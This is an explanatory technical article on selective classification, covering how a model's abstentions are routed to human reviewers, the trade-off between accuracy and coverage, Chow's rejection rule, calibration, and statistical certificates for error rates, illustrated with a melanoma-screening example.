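# Selective classification with human review: coverage and accuracy when uncertain cases go to people

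## A classifier that can decline to answer, and the people who take over

Selective classification is a form of machine learning in which a model may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier labels every case it receives, even the doubtful ones. A selective classifier also computes a confidence score and labels a case only when the score is high enough. Researchers call declining to answer "abstaining" or "rejecting". In medicine or lending, a person usually handles the cases the model declines.

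The method suits tasks where a model performs well, but not well enough to run alone. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, give the example of a pneumonia detector with 95% accuracy, which a hospital might be unable to use without human oversight. Abstention allows partial automation, in which the model decides the cases it handles reliably and staff decide the rest. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) adds that fewer mistakes can raise users' trust, and that people save time if they only have to step in on a small number of cases. Whether that number is small depends on how much accuracy the operator requires.

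### Coverage and accuracy in one example

Suppose a clinic has a model that estimates the probability that a photographed skin lesion is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The clinic tests it on 1,000 images whose true diagnosis is known, and makes it pick the likelier label, melanoma or not melanoma, every time. It gets 859 right, or 85.9%. The clinic wants at least 95%, so the model cannot be used without human review.

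Now the clinic lets the model abstain. It answers on 550 images, gets 524 of those right, and abstains on the other 450. *Coverage* is the share of all cases on which the model gives an answer, here 550 of 1,000, or 55%. *Selective accuracy* is the share of correct answers among the cases the model answers, here 524 of 550, or 95.3%. Some papers report *selective risk* instead, which is one minus selective accuracy (4.7%). If y is the true label, ŷ the model's output and ⊥ the symbol for abstaining, the definitions are:

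- coverage = Pr(ŷ ≠ ⊥)
- selective accuracy = Pr(ŷ = y | ŷ ≠ ⊥)

The clinic's dermatologists diagnose the remaining 450 images, and suppose they get 405 right. *System accuracy* is the share of correct final decisions over all cases, whether the model or a person made them. Here it is 524 plus 405 out of 1,000, or 92.9%, so the clinic misses its 95% target overall even though the model's answers meet it. The dermatologists fall below the target because they receive the hard cases, and the model would have got only 335 of the same 450 images right. Selective accuracy excludes those cases, so a clinic that tracks only that measure will not notice the shortfall.

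A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match frequencies. Of 100 images to which a calibrated model gives a melanoma probability of 0.9, 90 are melanomas, and of 100 images at 0.1, ten are. If only 75 of the 100 images at 0.9 were melanomas, the model would be overconfident, and a clinic that accepted every answer above 0.9 would let through more errors than it expected. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, warns that limited or noisy training data can cause this overconfidence.

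### The accuracy-coverage curve

For a yes/no label, one adjustable number, the *error tolerance* τ, can determine when the model abstains. It lies between 0 and 0.5. The model answers "melanoma" when its probability is above 1 − τ, answers "not melanoma" when the probability is below τ, and abstains in between. The 550 answers above correspond to τ = 0.10. Other settings might give the following counts on the same 1,000 images.

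| τ | Model abstains between | Answered | Right | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 300 | 294 | 30% | 98.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 550 | 524 | 55% | 95.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 750 | 694 | 75% | 92.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 900 | 799 | 90% | 88.8% |
| 0.50 | (never) | 1,000 | 859 | 100% | 85.9% |

The accuracy-coverage curve plots selective accuracy against coverage, with one point for each τ. Rabanser calls it the most common way to evaluate selective prediction. At τ = 0 the model abstains on everything, and at τ = 0.5 it answers everything except an exact tie. (A figure caption in Joren and colleagues reverses these two ends, contradicting the paper's own formula.) Other papers show the same information by plotting the share of rejected cases instead of coverage, or risk instead of accuracy.

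The clinic can choose a threshold based on either its target accuracy or the number of images its dermatologists can review. If the target is 95%, it chooses the largest coverage at which selective accuracy is at least 95%, which is 55% in the table. If its dermatologists can review only 250 of every 1,000 images, the classifier must answer the other 75%, and the clinic must accept a selective accuracy of 92.5%. Each row's accuracy is an average over all answered cases, and accuracy is lower on the cases added by raising the threshold. Raising τ from 0.10 to 0.20 adds 200 answers, of which 170 are right, so accuracy on those cases is 85%, well below the row's average of 92.5%.

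The shape of the curve depends on how well the model's confidence scores rank likely errors below other cases. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a threshold often needs only a correct ranking. Calibration lets the operator match each τ to an accuracy. Rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order leaves the model's trade-offs the same, which is why Rabanser argues that calibration alone cannot repair a bad ranking.

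Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two situations in which a model should abstain. In *ambiguity*, the model cannot determine the right label from the features it has. Some benign lesions look just like melanomas in a photograph, and more photographs of the same kind would not separate them. In *novelty*, the case is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because of a new camera or a rare type of lesion. A threshold on the label probability addresses ambiguity. Most classifiers in common use learn only how labels depend on images, not which images are typical, so an unusual image can receive a melanoma probability of 0.99 and pass the threshold. Catching such cases requires a separate check on the input.

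### Concepts, detectors and the front-end model

In the systems described so far, a dermatologist receives an image and returns a diagnosis. Some models let the dermatologist contribute less than a full diagnosis, because they make predictions from features that a person can check, called *concepts*. For skin lesions, the concepts include dots, streaks and irregular blood vessels. Joren and colleagues took a public collection of lesion images annotated in seven categories, including streaks, dots and globules, and vascular structures, and split these categories into 17 yes/no concepts.

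A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a label in two steps. First, its *concept detector* takes the image and gives the probability that each concept is present. Then its *front-end model* uses the list of concepts to give the probability of the label. The model is called a "bottleneck" because the image affects the diagnosis only through the concepts.

Suppose that for one lesion the detector is close to certain that dots are present and streaks are absent, but gives irregular vessels a probability of 0.5. The front-end model puts the chance of melanoma at 0.94 if the vessels are irregular and at 0.30 if they are not. Weighing the two equally gives 0.62, which lies between 0.10 and 0.90, so at τ = 0.10 the model abstains. A dermatologist then looks only at the vessels and states whether they are irregular. In this step, called a *confirmation*, the person's answer replaces the detector's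 probability. If the vessels are irregular, the melanoma probability rises to 0.94 and the model can answer. If they are regular, it falls to 0.30 and the model still abstains.

A model that works through concepts can be less accurate, since a list of features may leave out something the image shows. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared such models with ordinary networks on two tasks. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, a concept model whose two parts they trained separately did about as well as the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.435 against 0.441. In naming 200 species of birds, the same design got 24.0% of images wrong, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. Training the two parts together reduced the concept model's error to 19.9%. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the task and on how completely the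 concepts describe it. The concept model does well on X-rays partly because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade.

### What a person can do with an uncertain case

An operator who has set a threshold will usually want a guarantee that selective accuracy on future cases will reach the target, often with a stated probability such as 95%. The reviewer's actions affect both the coverage and how useful such a guarantee is.

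In the simplest arrangement, the model *defers* every case on which it abstains, passing the whole case to a person. The clinic's dermatologists diagnose all 450 images from scratch. The value of τ still determines coverage, so the clinic needs enough staff to handle all of these images. The guarantee applies only to the model's 550 answers, so the overall accuracy patients can expect also depends on how accurate the dermatologists are on the images that were hard for the model, which is still unknown.

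Deferring every uncertain case makes sense only if the person is more likely to get those cases right. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, and a doctor who is even worse. It may then be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty, and to defer only where the doctor is likely to be more accurate. Suppose 40 of the clinic's 450 deferred images are of this kind, and the model would get 26 right and the dermatologists 20. If the model answers those 40, system accuracy rises from 92.9% to 93.5% and coverage from 55% to 59%, but selective accuracy drops to 93.2%, below the clinic's target. It is then unclear which of the two accuracies a guarantee should cover, and how to establish in advance where the person is the better judge.

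A reviewer can also confirm a few concepts, as with the irregular vessels, and leave the diagnosis to the model. The aim is to raise coverage, since confirming a concept may turn an abstention into an answer. Calculation and testing are needed to determine which concepts are worth asking about and how many abstentions a given amount of confirming resolves. If the clinic tested its threshold on probabilities that came from the detector alone, it also has to check whether the guarantee still holds when answers rest partly on a reviewer's input, and what happens when the reviewer is mistaken.

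### Origins

The oldest of these ideas comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated worn print and noisy equipment as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, extended the analysis to pattern recognition in general and gave an optimal rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

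Chow's solutions assumed that the designer knows the probability distributions behind the data, which is rarely true in practice. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the field's current name, selective classification, and studied what a learner can guarantee from a finite sample. When the features fully determine the label and the learner chooses from a finite set of candidate rules, it can reach zero errors and still answer most cases, given enough data. For linear classifiers, a widely used family, however, they constructed a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every case.

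Work on the reviewers is more recent. Madras and colleagues introduced the term *learning to defer* in a paper posted in November 2017. Earlier methods penalized a model by a fixed amount for each abstention, whereas theirs bases the penalty on how wrong the human decision on that case turns out to be. The two penalties are equivalent only if the person is equally reliable on every case.

Models that predict concepts before predicting a label date back to at least 2009, when researchers used them to recognise faces and animals. Ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the design in 2020, using modern networks and allowing concepts to be corrected while the model is in use. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how later researchers have used language models to propose the concepts. In 2024 Joren and colleagues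 combined a concept bottleneck with abstention, so that people confirm concepts only on cases the model would otherwise leave unanswered. They called the result a conceptual safeguard.

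## Choosing the accuracy target and the rule for abstaining

An operator can state the goal of a selective classifier in three ways:

- Price per abstention: minimise the total cost of errors and abstentions.
- Required accuracy: maximise coverage while selective accuracy stays at or above a target.
- Required coverage: maximise selective accuracy while coverage stays at or above a target.

A price works when the operator can measure errors and reviews on one scale, such as money. This is often difficult, as when a clinic has to weigh minutes of a dermatologist's time against missed cancers. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) points out that the two may be measured in different units. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) found in simulations that the price strongly affects how many cases go unanswered, so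 a poor guess matters.

The other two goals don't require setting a price. They correspond to the clinic's two earlier options, a 95% accuracy target and a limit on how many images its dermatologists can review.

Papers use the names for these goals inconsistently. Pietraszek introduced *bounded improvement* for limiting the cost of errors and *bounded abstention* for limiting the share of unanswered cases. Franc and colleagues use both names the same way, although their preprint, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), uses "bounded coverage" for the second. Joren and colleagues seek the highest coverage at a required accuracy and call this bounded abstention, citing Franc and colleagues, who call it bounded improvement. Anyone comparing papers should check which quantity is limited.

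### Chow's rule

Chow solved the version with a price. Let an error cost 1, a right answer cost 0 and an abstention cost d. If the model's top probability for a case is p, its answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Abstaining costs d in every case. The model should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than d, that is, when

p < 1 − d.

The total cost is the sum of the costs of each case, so choosing the lower-cost option for each case minimizes the total. This assumes p is the true probability.

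Suppose a dermatologist's review costs the clinic $30 and an error costs $300. Then d is 0.1, and the model should abstain when its top probability is below 0.90. For a yes/no label, this is the same as setting the error tolerance τ to 0.10. The clinic's earlier test results agree. At τ = 0.10, the model made 26 errors and left 450 images for review, at a total cost of $21,300. The cost was $22,800 at τ = 0.05 and $24,300 at τ = 0.20. Answering every image would have cost $42,300, more than the $30,000 for having dermatologists review all of them. (If reviewers also make mistakes, d must include the cost of those.)

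With two labels, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the model would never abstain if the penalty for abstaining were 0.5 or more. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) accordingly describes the penalty as a number between 0 and 1/2.

Researchers still use this goal to score language models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t points for a right answer, deducts t points for a wrong one and gives zero for an abstention, where t is a chosen threshold. The average score equals coverage × (selective accuracy − t), so a model whose selective accuracy is below t scores lower than one that never answers. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns p − t points on average, so it should answer when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t.

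Chow assumed that all errors are equally bad, but a missed melanoma is usually worse than a false alarm. Later versions of the rule abstain when the loss from abstaining is lower than the expected loss from the best answer. Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed melanoma, 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.05 for an abstention. The rule then answers "not melanoma" when the melanoma probability is below 0.05, answers "melanoma" when it is above 0.75, and abstains in between, so the range for abstaining is no longer symmetrical around 0.5. A single accuracy target counts both errors equally, so a clinic that considers one error much worse than the other may prefer a separate limit on the error rate for each label. Franc and colleagues cite a 2008 method that sets such limits.

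### One strategy for all three goals

Franc and colleagues proved that all three goals lead to the same strategy if the true probabilities are known. The model picks the label with the lowest expected loss for each case, answers if that loss is below a threshold, and abstains if it is above. If several cases fall exactly on the threshold, the model may have to answer a random share of them. Franc and Prusa had earlier shown this for two of the goals, the penalty for abstaining and the required accuracy, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*.

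Suppose a strategy answers a case with a 20% chance of error and abstains on one with a 10% chance. Answering the second case instead of the first would keep coverage the same and reduce the expected number of errors, so the strategy is not the best under any of the three goals.

The goals differ only in where the operator sets the threshold. If each abstention carries a fixed penalty, the threshold equals that penalty. To reach a required coverage, the operator sorts the cases from safest to riskiest and answers them in that order until they make up the required share. To meet a required accuracy, the operator works down the same list until the average error of the answered cases reaches the limit. The clinic can therefore change its target or its type of goal by moving the threshold on an existing model, but methods that build the penalty into training need a new training run whenever the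 penalty changes.

### The accuracy guaranteed by calibrated probabilities

Real models only estimate the true probabilities. If the estimates are calibrated, a threshold on them guarantees a minimum accuracy. As Joren and colleagues state the result, a model that answers only when its top probability is at least 1 − τ has a selective accuracy of at least 1 − τ. For the clinic's model, the proof runs as follows:

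1. Take all images to which the model gives the same melanoma probability t. Because the model is calibrated, a share t of them are melanomas.
2. If t is at least 1 − τ, the model answers "melanoma". It is right on a share t of these images, which is at least 1 − τ.
3. If t is at most τ, the model answers "not melanoma". It is right on a share 1 − t, which is also at least 1 − τ.
4. Every answered image belongs to one of these groups. Selective accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their size, so it is at least 1 − τ as well.

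The same argument works for more than two labels if the top probability is calibrated, meaning that the model is right on a share t of the cases where its top probability is t. If the model instead overstates its chance of being right by up to 0.04, the guaranteed accuracy at τ = 0.10 falls from 90% to 86%.

The guarantee is conservative because it treats every answered case as if it were at the threshold, although most are more certain than that. To guarantee 95% accuracy, the clinic would set τ to 0.05 and answer 30% of images, with a measured accuracy of 98.0%. In its tests, τ = 0.10 gave 95.3% accuracy with 55% of images answered.

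### What a case-by-case threshold costs

A second example shows how much this caution can reduce coverage. A calibrated model receives 1,000 cases, and its operator requires a selective accuracy of 97%. The model's confidence, here its top probability, is 0.99 on 500 cases, 0.95 on 200, 0.80 on 200 and 0.60 on 100.

| Cases the model answers | Number | Expected errors | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
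|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 99.0% |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 700 | 15 | 70% | 97.9% |
| 0.99 and 0.95, plus 35 cases at 0.80 | 735 | 22 | 73.5% | 97.0% |
| 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 | 900 | 55 | 90% | 93.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 95 | 100% | 90.5% |

If the operator requires a confidence of at least 0.97 on each case, the model answers only the first 500. If the operator instead requires an average of 97%, the model can also answer the 200 cases at 0.95, because the average is still 97.9%. At 97% accuracy, 700 answers may include 21 errors, and only 15 are expected, so the model can also answer some cases at 0.80. Each of these adds 0.20 expected errors but raises the number allowed by only 0.03, so it uses up 0.17 of the remaining six errors. The model can therefore answer 35 of them.

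Under the strategy of Franc and colleagues, the threshold here is a 20% chance of error, even though the target is an average of 3%. The model answers a random 35 of the 200 cases at the threshold, and it has to choose randomly only because so many cases have the same score. When scores vary continuously, ties are rare and the model can answer everything up to the threshold. An operator who does not want chance to decide which equally doubtful patients see a doctor can stop at 70%.

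The threshold also shows how many reviews the accuracy target treats as equivalent to one error. Under Chow's rule, a model answers cases with up to a 20% chance of error when an abstention is considered one fifth as bad as an error. A 97% accuracy target that produces this threshold therefore equates one error with five reviews. An operator who considers an error as bad as 50 reviews would need a stricter target.

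The case-by-case threshold limits the chance of error at each confidence level. The average target lets the model answer some cases with a one-in-five chance of error, as long as enough easy cases offset them. If the number of cases at 0.99 fell from 500 to 250 and the model otherwise answered the same cases, selective accuracy under the average target would drop to 96.0%, below the target. The case-by-case threshold would still give 99%. With real data, the accuracy at each confidence level is estimated from a limited sample, so an operator who relies on the average also needs a margin for chance variation.

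### Confidence scores

All of these rules depend on sorting cases by their chance of error. The usual score is the model's top probability, which requires no extra computation. If the probabilities are correct and all errors are equally serious, this score gives the best order. It is also a strong baseline in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) cites a large 2023 comparison in which other scores often failed to beat it.

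A *deep ensemble* trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. When the networks disagree about an image, the average moves away from 0 and 1, so the confidence drops. This can reveal a doubtful case on which any single network would have been confident. However, training and running several networks takes more computation than using one.

Rabanser's thesis offers an alternative that needs less computation, based on *training dynamics*, the way a network's predictions change during training. The method saves copies of one network at intervals and compares their predictions. An image whose predicted label keeps changing gets a low score. This requires only one training run and no change to the network's design or training objective. Rabanser reports that it matched or exceeded the best existing methods.

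Other methods train the model to abstain. SelectiveNet (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) adds an output that determines whether the model answers, and trains it together with the classifier. An operator can instead train a separate score for a finished classifier, using examples of its correct and incorrect predictions. Franc and colleagues developed two such methods, which also work for classifiers that don't produce probabilities. In their experiments, which they describe as a proof of concept, the better method consistently outperformed common baselines.

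Language models need different confidence scores when they write answers instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. One option is the likelihood the model assigns to the words of its answer. Another is self-verification, in which the same model judges whether its answer is correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen-7B could answer 46.3% of the questions at a 10% error rate with self-verification, compared with 0.9% with the average likelihood per word.

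The advantage was smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Qwen-7B answered 80% of the questions, its error rate was 44.4% with the average likelihood and 39.5% with self-verification. The total likelihood of the answer did better than both, at 37.5%. The best score depended on the questions, so an operator should compare scores on cases from the intended task. These results come from small open models and may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

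### Why ranking matters separately from calibration

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have confidence scores that are useless for deciding when to abstain. The model in the 1,000-case example is right on 90.5% of all cases. Another model with the same accuracy that gave every case a confidence of 0.905 would be calibrated, but its scores could not separate safe cases from risky ones, so no threshold would bring its accuracy to 97%.

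An overconfident model can still rank cases correctly. Overconfidence then does not lower its accuracy-coverage curve, but the operator has to set the threshold using labelled cases instead of relying on the model's probabilities.

Many operators recalibrate a model after training, and the choice of method affects the ranking:

- *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw scores by a constant. With two labels this never changes the order of cases. With more labels it can change the order slightly.
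- *Isotonic regression* fits a curve that never decreases, so it does not reverse the order of any two cases.
- *Histogram binning* replaces all scores within a range by one value, which can destroy useful differences. If it merged the groups at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, all 900 cases would get a confidence of 0.939. The model would still be calibrated, but its coverage at 97% accuracy would fall from 73.5% to zero.

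Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect with three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but barely changed the accuracy-coverage curve. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts doubtful labels during training, improved both slightly. Ensembles of five networks improved the curve most.

They also suggest checking a ranking by training a second model to predict where the first will be wrong. If the second model identifies errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can still be improved.

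A stricter threshold can lower accuracy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding this: the model must never be more accurate, on average, on the cases that a stricter threshold removes than on those that remain. This is because accuracy before the change is a weighted average of accuracy on the two groups. Suppose a new camera produced 100 of the 500 cases at confidence 0.99, and the model gets only 75 of those 100 right. Accuracy on all 500 cases falls to 94.2%, below the 95% for the cases at confidence 0.95. Raising the threshold to exclude the cases at 0.95 would then lower both coverage and accuracy. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests language models on scientific claims, uses a similar assumption to show that risk falls as coverage falls.

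### What limits coverage under a perfect ranking

Suppose a score ranked every right answer above every wrong one. If the model's accuracy without abstention is a, it could answer a share a of all cases without error. Any further answers would be wrong, so at a higher coverage c its selective accuracy would be a/c. Rabanser and Papernot use this curve as an upper bound. The highest possible coverage at a target accuracy is therefore a divided by the target, or 100% if the model already meets the target.

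For the 1,000-case example, the upper bound on coverage is 0.905/0.97, or 93.3%, but the model reached only 73.5%. The clinic's melanoma model could in principle answer 90.4% of images at its 95% target, but it answers 55%. Even a perfect score for deciding when to abstain could not take either model to full coverage, because abstaining doesn't correct the model's wrong answers. Raising the upper bound at the same target requires a more accurate model.

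Language models can also fall far below the bound. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested six open models on content moderation and let each answer only the half of the items on which it was most confident. All six did better than they would have by abstaining at random. The error rate of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 46.4% to 33.2%. Both models were right on more than half of the items overall, so a perfect ranking would have left no errors in the answered half.

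Ranking is only one source of this gap. Rabanser and Papernot list four others:

- Some cases are ambiguous, so even the best classifier would sometimes get them wrong.
- The model may be too simple to learn the best available rule.
- A small test sample makes the threshold and the measured accuracy imprecise.
- Training may stop short of the best solution, or new cases may differ from the training data.

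In their experiments, the gap was wider for smaller networks and for images whose labels human annotators disagreed about. The list is a useful guide to possible causes, but their formula for adding them up does not give a reliable upper limit on the gap. For example, suppose every case has a 20% chance of being positive and the classifier always answers "positive". The terms of the formula add up to 0.2, but at 10% coverage the actual gap is 0.8.

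If the 200 cases at confidence 0.80 contain signs of error that the model's confidence does not reflect, an ensemble or a trained score may separate the right answers from the wrong ones and raise coverage above 73.5%. If the cases are ambiguous given the available image, no score computed from that image can separate them. Raising coverage then requires new information, such as a second photograph or a person's observation.

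## Proving the accuracy target from a limited sample

At τ = 0.10, the clinic's melanoma model got 524 of 550 answers right, or 95.3%, just above the 95% target. On another 1,000 images the figure might be 94% or 97%. A *certificate* replaces the measured figure with a limit that allows for this chance variation, such as "with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the model's answers are wrong". A certificate requires labelled cases but doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated.

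### Why a threshold that passes a test can miss the target

Suppose the error limit is 5%, and 6% of the answers at some threshold are wrong in the long run. A sample of 100 answers will contain five or fewer errors 44% of the time, so the threshold will often appear to meet the target.

Comparing several thresholds on the same sample adds to the problem, because an operator who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best-looking one tends to pick one that did well there partly by chance. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) call this a winner's curse in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*.

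Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often such thresholds fail. They compared a naive rule, which takes the highest coverage at which the observed error rate is within the limit, with three rules that use an upper bound on the error rate instead. Each simulated trial used 200 labelled cases to set the threshold and 5,000 new cases to check it. The naive rule exceeded a 5% limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. On random splits of two real datasets, it exceeded its limit in 20% to 68% of splits for detecting faulty machines by sound and in 34% to 52% for detecting AI-generated images.

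The naive rule never had a guarantee, so these failures do not contradict any theorem. Zhou and Wang worry that practitioners use the rule and then describe their systems as "risk-controlled".

### The procedure

An operator can certify a threshold in six steps:

1. **Freeze the pipeline.** Fix the model, the confidence score and all processing before and after them. A later change, including letting people confirm concepts, requires a fresh look at the guarantee.
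2. **Set aside a certification set.** These are labelled cases, unused in training, from the same population that the system will serve. Papers often call this a calibration set.
3. **Fix the candidate thresholds.** Choose them, the target and the confidence level before looking at the labels in the certification set.
4. **Bound the error rate.** For each candidate, count the answered cases and the errors among them, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
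5. **Correct for the number of candidates.** To keep the total chance of a mistaken bound at 5% with five candidates, allow each bound a 1% chance. This is the *Bonferroni correction*.
6. **Keep the candidate with the most coverage whose bound is within the limit.** If none passes, the model has no certified threshold and should abstain on every case.

The usual bound in step 4 is the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which comes from the binomial distribution. If the model made k errors in m answers, the bound is the error rate U that solves

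Pr(at most k errors in m answers, if the true error rate is U) = δ,

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is too low. At any error rate above U, a result this good would have a probability below δ.

Suppose the clinic had fixed the five settings of τ in its table in advance and used none of the 1,000 images in training. Each bound then has δ = 0.01. At τ = 0.05, six errors in 300 answers give a bound of 4.8%, within the 5% limit. At τ = 0.10, 26 errors in 550 answers give a bound of 7.3%, so this setting fails even though its observed error rate is 4.7%. The remaining settings also fail because their observed error rates are already above 5%. So the clinic can certify 95% accuracy only at 30% coverage, and its dermatologists have to review 700 of every 1,000 images instead of 450.

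### How many labelled cases a certificate takes

If the model makes no errors in m answers, the Clopper-Pearson condition reduces to (1 − U)^m = δ. To certify 99% accuracy at 95% confidence, the operator needs 0.99^m ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 299 answers. A single error raises this requirement considerably. The following figures assume one threshold chosen in advance.

| Errors among the answers | Answers needed for 95% accuracy | Answers needed for 99% accuracy |
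|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

Three errors in 300 answers is an observed error rate of exactly 1%, but it is only enough to certify that the true error rate is at most 2.56%. The table gives the number of answers needed, and the certification set must be larger because it also includes the cases the model sends to people. At 30% coverage, getting 299 answers takes about 1,000 labelled cases.

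The sample must also be larger when the observed error rate is close to the limit. Even if the clinic had tested only τ = 0.10, the bound would have been 6.5%. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% would take roughly 17,000 answers if the observed rate stayed at 4.7%. A setting between 0.05 and 0.10 might pass with far fewer answers, but testing each extra setting slightly raises every bound.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how coverage grows with the size of the certification set. The test used a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories with 92.9% accuracy. The error limit was 5%, and the bounds had to hold simultaneously for 315 combinations of confidence score, threshold and sample size. With the best-performing score and a certification set of 250 images, the network could answer 70.8% of test images at the certified threshold. Coverage rose to 80.6% with 500 images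 and 84.8% with 1,000. Another score, based on distances inside the network, ranked errors less well, and no threshold could be certified for it with 250 images.

With 1,000 images, the limit was 5%, the certified bound was 4.03%, and the error rate on the test images was 2.05%. Gogulapati warns against confusing these three numbers. Only the bound supports a guarantee, and it is higher than the measured rate largely because it has to cover 315 combinations at once. The results come from one network trained once, so the exact coverage figures may not apply to other models.

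### The 2017 algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought this kind of guarantee to modern networks. Their algorithm, *selection with guaranteed risk*, takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a permitted error rate and a value of δ. It sorts the certification cases by confidence and then runs a binary search:

1. Set the threshold at the middle case and compute the binomial bound for the cases above it.
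2. If the bound is below the permitted error rate, move to a lower threshold, which gives more coverage. Otherwise, move to a higher one.
3. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

With m certification cases, the search takes log₂ m steps, rounded up, and each bound uses δ divided by the number of steps. For 5,000 cases, δ is divided by 13, a much smaller correction than dividing it by 5,000 to cover every possible threshold. The algorithm returns the last threshold it examined and its bound, so the operator should check that this bound is within the limit.

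Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ = 0.001. On the ten-category photographs, a network with about 93.5% accuracy could answer 78.6% of new images with an error rate guaranteed to be at most 1%, and its measured error rate was 0.92%. On a harder set with 100 categories, a 2% guarantee left only 21.3% coverage. The measured error rate stayed below the bound in every test they reported. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

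### The choice of bound

Operators can also choose from several other bounds, including the *Hoeffding bound*, which adds a margin to the observed error rate that depends only on the sample size and δ. It is simple, but it ignores that the observed error rate varies less from sample to sample when errors are rare. A *betting bound* treats each labelled case as a bet against the claim that the error rate is at least R, and rejects that claim once the winnings are large enough. It also works when a prediction can be partly wrong, such as when the loss is the share of mislabelled pixels.

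For a true error rate of 10% and 200 cases, Zhou and Wang found average upper bounds of 14.3% with Clopper-Pearson, 15.6% with betting and 18.7% with Hoeffding. The difference is greater at strict limits. With 200 candidate thresholds, a limit of 5% and δ = 0.1, Clopper-Pearson needs 149 answers without an error, while Hoeffding needs about 1,520. Even a model that made no errors on a certification set of 200 cases would therefore fail under Hoeffding.

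In the simulations, the Hoeffding bound certified no coverage in eight of nine settings. When the model was wrong on 10% of all cases and the error limit was also 10%, the Clopper-Pearson bound certified 54.5% coverage and the betting bound 49.4%. None of the 2,700 certified runs exceeded its limit. At a 5% limit, even these two bounds certified less than 1% coverage, because 200 cases were too few for a model with that error rate.

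A betting bound can certify more coverage than Clopper-Pearson. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compared bounds on a small dataset for recognising what a user's request is about. At a 10% error limit, Clopper-Pearson and the betting bound both certified 18.5% coverage, against 3.4% for Hoeffding. At a 20% limit, the betting bound certified 41.1%, Clopper-Pearson 32.9% and Hoeffding 14.4%.

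### Certifying a complete pipeline

The binomial bound needs only a count of answers and errors, so it can cover a system with many stages. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) certifies one that answers mathematics problems. A language model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the system groups them by final answer. A second model translates the most common answers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and the system searches for a proof of each. It gives a proved answer only if enough of the 32 solutions support it, and otherwise abstains.

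The certificate covers the final answer from the whole frozen pipeline, which matters because the individual stages are unreliable. In a manual check of a small sample, Bourigault and colleagues estimated that only about 43% of the proved statements faithfully expressed the original problem. The bound still holds because it is based on comparing final answers with reference answers, which counts wrong answers regardless of which stage caused them. The certificate does not cover answers from a fallback method used when the system abstains.

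Bourigault and colleagues compared two ways to test 125 candidate settings, using 151 certification problems, a 15% limit on errors and 95% confidence. The first corrects for testing all 125 settings, which allows each bound only a 0.04% chance of being wrong. A setting then needs at least 49 answers to pass, even if all are correct. With the original translation model, the system found a proof for only 28% of problems, or about 42 of 151. That was too few to meet the minimum, and the approach failed in all 20 random splits of the data.

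The second approach chooses one setting on separate development data, here 76 problems, and tests only that setting on the certification set. It needs no correction, so 19 answers without an error are enough, and it passed in 12 of 20 splits. However, the operator must use labelled cases to choose the setting and cannot try another on the same certification set if the first fails.

Using a better translation model helped more than changing the method. With a model specialised in formal proofs, the system found proofs for 79% of problems. The first method then certified the accuracy target in 17 of 20 splits, and the second in all 20. In the certified splits, the system answered about 48% of test problems with 98% accuracy.

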